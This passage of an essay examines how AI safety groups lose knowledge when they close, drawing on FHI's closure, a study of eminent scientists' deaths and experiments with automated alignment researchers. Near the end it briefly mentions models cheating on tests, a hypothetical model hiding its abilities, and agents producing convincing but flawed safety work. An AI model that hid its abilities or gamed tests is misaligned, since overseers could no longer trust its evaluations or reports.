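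- give two people control of every important account, and register the domain name in the group's own name
- deposit the code and data from each finished project, with restricted access where necessary
- send the funder a yearly list of work that only one person could continue
- name a successor that has agreed to take over its records.

A funder could also promise to pay for an orderly closure. For the imaginary group, paying three people for three months would cost 7.5% of a year's staff budget. The funder should probably hold this money itself, because a group in financial trouble will be tempted to spend it on staying open.

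The host needs to sign too if it controls the group's computers and website, as Oxford controlled FHI's. A funder has the most influence over a university before paying the grant, so that is the time to agree on how long departing staff will keep their access.

Requiring a set number of recorded lessons would be less useful, since NASA had such a rule and many managers ignored the database it produced. Funders can't force a group to pass on skill, but they could pay for a departing employee and a successor to overlap for a month. Many grants pay for a fixed number of posts, so a group can't hire the successor until the old post is empty.

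## When is lost knowledge irreplaceable?

Overlapping appointments, interviews and archives all cost money, so it makes sense to spend it on knowledge that nobody else could easily supply. A truck factor shows what a group would lose if someone left. It doesn't show whether another organization already knows the same things. Four questions help to estimate the loss to the whole field:

1. Did only this group have the knowledge?
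2. Does anyone still practise it?
3. What would rediscovery cost, in money and time?
4. Would it still be useful?

The table applies them to OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong training and to FHI's way of choosing problems. The cost in the last column is illustrative.

| Question | Methods for weak-to-strong training | FHI's shared judgement about what to study |
|---|---|---|
| Only this group? | No, OpenAI published a paper and code | Mostly, though former members took parts of it with them |
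| Still practised? | Yes, at Anthropic and elsewhere | By individuals, but no longer by the group |
| Cost of rediscovery? | About $18,000 and five days for a strong new method on small models | Perhaps $2.25 million for five researchers over three years, with no guarantee of success |
| Still useful? | Probably, if the methods work on newer models | Yes, for anyone who wants to study neglected long-term questions |

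A group can turn its answers into a rough estimate:

expected loss = chance that nobody else has it × chance that someone will need it × cost of rediscovery

The imaginary alignment group's training engineer knows why the code uses its settings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that nobody else knows this and a 50% chance that someone will need to. If working it out again would take two people three months and cost $75,000, the expected loss is $30,000. A month's overlap with a successor costs $12,500, so it would be worth it even if it saved only half of what she knows. These numbers are invented too, and the formula fails if rediscovery would come too late to help.

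### Why a field might recover

In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Anders Sandberg describes an "ecological succession" of organizations and movements. The transhumanists of the 1990s, who wanted to transform human life with technology, gave rise to the rationalist movement, which gave rise to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He hopes for several institutes that think differently, partly for "metapopulation resilience". In ecology, a species with several separate populations can survive the loss of one because the others may recolonize its territory. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, for example, shared FHI's central subject and outlived it.

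Sandberg also sees some benefit in closing. He thinks FHI's members may have shared a picture of the future that needed to be challenged more, and mentions a friend's suggestion that every organization should close after 20 years and start again only if it is still useful. In the final report, he credits FHI with "great fitness in propagating successors", but adds that many of them have different goals or are not much like FHI.

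One person who commented online on FHI's closure wrote that its mission is safe because dozens of organizations and thousands of people now carry it on. The commenter also recalled a time when FHI was nearly alone and its ideas might have been lost if it had closed. In its first years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director. If it had closed in 2008, its knowledge would have been much harder to replace than it was in 2024.

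Research on whole brain emulation, the idea of reproducing a particular brain in software, survived for 16 years without a large institute of its own, which supports the optimists. FHI held a workshop on the subject in 2007 and published a research plan a year later. Few people worked on it afterwards, but a follow-up workshop in Oxford in 2023 brought back many of the original participants, along with newcomers.

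The sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists commonly make the same discovery independently, as Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did with natural selection. If an idea follows from what many researchers already know, the closure of one group may only delay its discovery.

But the historical record is biased, because it leaves out the discoveries that everyone missed. Multiple discovery is also better evidence about ideas than about skill. Western scientists, for example, took about twenty years to repeat the Russian measurements of sapphire.

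### Why it might not

A member of FHI whom Sandberg quotes thought the institute had depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. The member wrote that an ordinary manager copying its structure without them would create something like a "cargo cult", which imitates the outward form of something and expects the same results. Short contracts and few planning meetings, for example, would not produce good ideas by themselves.

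The same member thought people could replicate FHI to some extent, because FHI had shown that such an institute was possible and its culture had spread to other networks. The "cargo cult" warning therefore applies mainly to people who know FHI only from a description. Several former members starting again together would have a much better chance of replicating it.

The second objection is that lost knowledge may be recovered too late. Suppose a safety team closes and its successors need three years to rebuild its method for detecting deceptive models. If a company needs the method in two years to decide whether a model is safe to release, it will have to delay the release or decide without it. A field's eventual recovery should therefore be less reassuring to anyone who expects AI to surpass people within a few years.

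But short timelines also make some knowledge less valuable. If MIRI's leaders were right that agent foundations research was too slow, losing knowledge of it would do little harm unless governments slowed AI development. The argument from urgency is strongest for tools and skills that people could use now.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies?

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) measures how research areas change after losing a prominent figure. It covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research.

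They used PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to find papers on the same subject as each paper a scientist had led in the last five years of life. Treating each set of papers as a small subfield gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost an eminent scientist. They compared these with 31,142 subfields built around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. Each of those papers came from the same journal and year as the paper it was matched to, with similar numbers of authors and citations and a lead scientist of similar age.

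In simplified form, their model was:

expected papers(i,t) = exp[β₁ × after(i,t) + β₂ × after(i,t) × died(i) + other effects]

The variable after(i,t) is 1 in the years following the death and 0 before it. For a comparison subfield, the date of death is taken from the subfield it is matched to. Died(i) is 1 if subfield i lost its star, and the other effects account for the calendar year, the subfield's age and its fixed characteristics. The effect of the death is exp(β₂) − 1. For papers by the star's former collaborators, β₂ was −0.232, which corresponds to a fall of 20.7%.

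| Who wrote the papers | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Former collaborators | −20.7% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% |
| All authors | +5.2%, but too imprecise to rule out no change |

Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers to begin with, so the total did not fall. The researchers left out the star's own papers, so the drop among collaborators is not simply due to the star no longer publishing.

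Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no earlier work in the subfield, and their arrival seems to have improved it. Among papers by people who had never worked with the star, the number in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

This is good evidence that a subject can recover, but it doesn't show that the old knowledge survived. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions using ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers citing none of the subfield's earlier work rose by about 14%, while the number citing some of it did not rise. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the newcomers did not publish more overall, so they had probably shifted work away from other subjects.

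When an institute closes, the whole group may scatter, but its members can still answer questions and may continue their work elsewhere. Nobody can ask anything of a scientist who has died, although most of the scientist's collaborators keep their jobs and laboratories.

The timing of a death also has little to do with the state of the subject, whereas an institute may close because funders have lost interest, which would discourage newcomers too. In the study, outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant scientist. A small AI safety group working on a neglected problem may have no outsiders waiting to enter. The field also has far fewer people to draw on than American medicine, whose schools and academic centres had over 200,000 faculty members in 2015.

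Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to other fields. They expect insiders to take over more often when research needs expensive, specialized equipment, and they don't know whether industrial laboratories would follow the same pattern. Both reasons for caution apply to teams inside AI companies, where an outsider with a good idea may have no access to the models.

### Does old know-how expire?

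Some knowledge can't be replaced but has little value. If a company deletes an old model, nobody can study it again to learn which prompts confused it, but few people will need to know.

Research by AI agents gives indirect evidence that institutional knowledge can be narrow. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on new tasks, the agents' best method for weak-to-strong training recovered 94% of the performance gap in mathematics but only 47% in coding.

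Anthropic concluded that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given. If human researchers do the same, some of their know-how will stop being useful when their company moves to a new model. But these tests compared different tasks and models at a single point in time, so they can't show how quickly know-how becomes outdated. The lack of a clear gain on a production-scale Claude model is also weak evidence, because staff tried only one method there and scored it simply.

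More general knowledge, such as how models tend to cheat on tests, should last longer. Knowing why a team designed a test a certain way remains useful as long as anyone uses the test.

Old details can also become valuable again. Suppose a new model turns out to have been hiding its abilities, and investigators want to know when the company's models began doing so. Training logs that nobody had opened for years would become important, and so would the people who could interpret them.

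### Could AI systems rediscover it?

AI agents could make many lost results cheap to replace. The nine agents in the weak-to-strong study cost about $22 an hour each. Having two people rediscover the training engineer's settings would cost $75,000, which would buy about 3,400 hours of agent time at that rate. An agent could also repeat a failed experiment that nobody wrote up, which might cost a new group much less than having its researchers spend a month on it.

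*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents beat experienced researchers at reducing bad behaviour in models. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not trained for, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents the human researchers' ideas at the start did not improve their results, so losing a group's ideas may do little damage for problems like these.

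In the weak-to-strong study, agents without different starting points quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers. Even vague suggestions were enough to keep their ideas varied. A closed group's list of untried approaches might therefore be useful to agents, even if its detailed plans were not.

Both experiments gave the agents a score to improve. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong training because it was "unusually well-suited to automation", and says most alignment problems are less tidy. It suggests that agents might make up for poor research judgement by trying very many ideas. That is plausible when a computer can quickly reject the bad ones, but much less so for a question such as which risks an institute should study, where the answer might not become clear for decades. Even for alignment research,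 Anthropic calls measuring success "enormously challenging".

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that, besides making slow progress, a company might wrongly believe it had made its next model safe. Alignment research includes important tasks that are hard to define and supervise, so AI systems could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the systems were not trying to deceive anyone. The paper gives reasons to expect such errors, but the two experiments can't show how common they would be, because their designers chose problems with measurable results.

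If that argument is right, experienced judgement would become more valuable as AI agents made research cheaper, because somebody has to decide which results to trust. A company that disbanded a safety team because agents could repeat its experiments might lose the people best able to find mistakes in the agents' work.

Agents also can't recover facts about the past by running new experiments. They could find settings that work as well as the training engineer's, but they would have to ask her or read her notes to learn which alternatives she had tried and why she rejected them. They couldn't repeat a test on a model that its developer had deleted. If an outside organization had trusted a particular member of a safety team with sensitive information, the team's successor would have to earn that trust again.
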